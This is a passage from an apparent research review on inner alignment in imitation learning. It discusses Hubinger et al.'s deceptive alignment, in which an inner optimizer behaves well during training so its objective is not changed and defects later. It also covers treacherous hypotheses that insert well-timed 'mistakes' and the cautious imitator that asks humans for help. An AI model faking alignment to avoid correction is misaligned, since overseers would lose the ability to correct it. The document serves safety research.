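Their other objection is that working out a plan doesn't carry it out. A planning procedure needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects. Suppose an imitator simulates someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account. The procedure outputs a list of keystrokes, which is only stored in the memory of the computer running the imitator. No computers are made unless something sends the emails and spends the money. The planning procedure could cause harm directly if its possible actions were to write values into that memory, but simulating a person doesn't require giving it those actions.

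This shows that an imitator's ability to plan doesn't imply that it contains a planner with its own influence on the world. A simulated plan can still do harm, because engineers connect the imitator's output to something that acts on it. If the copy of the driver predicts that the driver will plan a route across the square, the van crosses the square. Safety then depends on whether the person would really follow the simulated plan, as in Krueger's argument.

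Cohen and Hutter also discuss a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky. Accurate prediction may require a system to choose what to think about, and the part that makes these choices may pursue accuracy as a goal. That part might try to take control of more resources, since they would help it make better predictions.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the part's choices have only ever affected the computation in which they occur. The part may need detailed knowledge of the outside world to predict people, but it doesn't need to know how its own choices could change that world. A model of its choices that stops at the end of the computation is simpler and explains everything the part has observed. They assume that the computation has no accidental effects on the outside world, and they consider such effects unlikely because computer designers work hard to prevent them.

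### Imitating to avoid being changed

An independent planner could also imitate on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. An inner optimizer with the wrong objective performs well during training so that its objective isn't changed, then pursues that objective once training can no longer change it.

They illustrate it with an agent that moves around a small grid for five episodes. Its training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change the agent only after the first and second episodes. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its objective with A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three.

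Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The inner optimizer must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, be able to model what the training selects for, and expect the threat of being changed to end at some point. They suggest that the optimizer could learn about its training from its input, as people learned about evolution. They argue only that deceptive alignment might happen.

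Applied to imitation, the argument describes a model with two parts. One part predicts what the person would do, and the other is a planner that passes on the prediction during training and waits for an opportunity to output something else. The model's behaviour in training would look the same as an honest imitator's.

Cohen and Hutter first point out that the examples in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* concern reinforcement learning, where long-term objectives may be useful to an agent trained to earn rewards over time. A part of an imitator only has to help with the current prediction, so there is no reason for it to represent a world that continues after the next parameter update. There is also no reason for it to treat a future version of the model as itself, even if it has the information that neural networks undergo training.

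Their other reply is that training would erode the planner. During training, the planner's only useful act is to approve the other part's prediction. "A rock could do that," they write. A constant "yes" would give the same output with less machinery, and the planner's parameters would be more useful for predicting unusual cases. Each update would therefore tend to change the planner, which could do little to steer the updates because it has only one acceptable action.

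Hubinger and colleagues had considered a different outcome, which they call crystallization. Once the inner optimizer cooperates completely, its real objective no longer affects the output, so training puts little pressure on that objective to change. They note that random drift, or penalties on complexity and running time, could still change it.

A simple calculation shows why the speed of erosion is uncertain. Suppose the planner's approval is a number between 0 and 1, given by σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With everything else fixed, the training signal that changes z is proportional to σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). This factor is 0.25 at z = 0 but about 0.000045 at z = 10, where approval is almost 1, so the signal through this route is about 5,500 times weaker. Other routes through the network, or a penalty on large parameters, might still erode the planner, and a real planner need not be connected in this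 way.

Cohen and Hutter call their reply "not a knockdown argument" and have less confidence in it than in arguments that don't depend on the network's architecture. If the network reuses parameters, the planner and the predictor may overlap, but Cohen and Hutter think the planner would still degrade. They compare this to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists in audio recordings. If engineers then train it only on pictures, the shared parameters become better suited to pictures and the network gradually loses its ability to recognise artists.

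The case against deceptive alignment in an imitator is plausible but depends on the details of training. It also applies only while the system is an imitator, because later reinforcement learning could supply the long-term objective that imitation gives the system no reason to develop.

### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Engineers might not have to settle these arguments if they could keep a bad hypothesis about the person from determining what the system does. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) developed the cautious imitator, which takes each action with the lowest plausible probability and otherwise asks for help. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced their paper, presents this imitator as a way to limit what an inner optimizer could accomplish.

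The imitator starts with a weighted set of hypotheses about the person. It updates the weights only when the person chooses an action, so it can't repeat the cloned lever-pullers' error of treating its own actions as the person's. Before each decision, it ranks the hypotheses from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses and makes the imitator more cautious.

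Suppose the system gives a weight of 0.9 to the true account of the driver and 0.1 to a treacherous one, which makes the same predictions until a certain morning, when it predicts that the driver will cross the square. With α = 0.01, the system keeps both. That morning, the lowest probability that either account gives is zero for road A, zero for road B and 0.001 for the square, so the system asks the driver with the remaining probability of 0.999. If the driver chooses A or B, the treacherous account is refuted and never influences the system again.

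The van's chance of crossing the square that morning is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.2%, which is twice the driver's usual rate. In general, if the true hypothesis is among those the system keeps, and θ is the probability of asking, then

P(action) ≤ (1 + θ) · P(the person takes that action)

The factors multiply over a sequence of decisions, as they do for a quantilizer that makes a new choice each time. The system is therefore much better protected if requests for help become rare.

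Cohen and colleagues prove that they do. Let w be the true hypothesis's starting weight and |A| the number of possible actions. The expected sum of θ³ over all future decisions is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum covers an endless future, so a finite limit means that the probability of asking must approach zero, although the system may never stop asking entirely. With a probability of at least 1 − α/w, the system never discards the true hypothesis.

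Unlike earlier theory, these results don't require the environment to restart after a mistake, so they also apply to a driver who can't replace a crashed van.

They tested the method on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each recommendation has four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and the agent varies them at random to suit each client. The imitator has to choose among 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's probabilities. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly come from the wrong probabilities.

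Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients needed recommendations on about three-eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on requests is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too high to usefully estimate how often the system will ask. The set of hypotheses also included the true one by design.

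The paper's guarantee about dangerous events is strongest for things the person would never do. The system never does them either, as long as it keeps the true hypothesis. For events that are merely unlikely, the proven limit is extremely weak. With three roads, a starting weight of 0.01 for the truth and α = 0.0001, the limit over 250 mornings is informative only if the driver's own probability of causing the event is below about e^(−7,700,000).

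All these results require the set to contain an exact account of the person. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, and that engineers would have to estimate w, the starting weight of that account, to choose α. The limit on dangerous events also requires that the world and the person respond to an action in the same way whether the system or the person chose it. Because α has to be smaller than w, the limit on requests grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so halving w, and α with it, makes the limit about 16 times larger.

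A commenter on the announcement explained why the number of requests could be large in practice too. If there are N hypotheses, one true and each of the others treacherous on a different occasion, the system may have to make about N requests, because it can't identify the true one in advance. The commenter thought that the true hypothesis about a person might start with a weight below 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴, which would make N impossibly large.

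One of the paper's authors replied that ordinary observations would quickly eliminate most wrong hypotheses, since few of them would predict even the first paragraph the system reads. After that, the number of requests would depend mainly on the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' weight to the truth's. Another commenter sketched a method for people whose behaviour isn't random. The method needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ requests if the treacherous hypotheses have a combined weight of at most ε and the truth has at least δ. But nobody knows that ratio, and a participant thought it might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

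The high estimates draw partly on an argument Paul Christiano made in 2016. A system that considers every possible explanation of its data will consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings in some other world are producing the data. Those beings might reproduce human behaviour accurately long enough for the system to trust this hypothesis, and then insert a well-timed "mistake" that serves their interests.

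Cohen and Hutter reply that such beings would need a way of choosing which world to imitate, so a hypothesis that draws the data directly from the same range of worlds, without the beings, is simpler. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own world. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a commenter rejected a similar argument because the simplest program for making good predictions on a particular computer need not describe how the world works. The program might predict accurately by reasoning about which parts of the world matter.

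Training a neural network usually produces one model, not a ranked set of hypotheses, so comparing many hypotheses would add computation to every decision. Asking for help also takes time. The van can wait at the depot until the driver answers, but if many systems depended on this method, the same unfamiliar event could make them all stop and request help at once.
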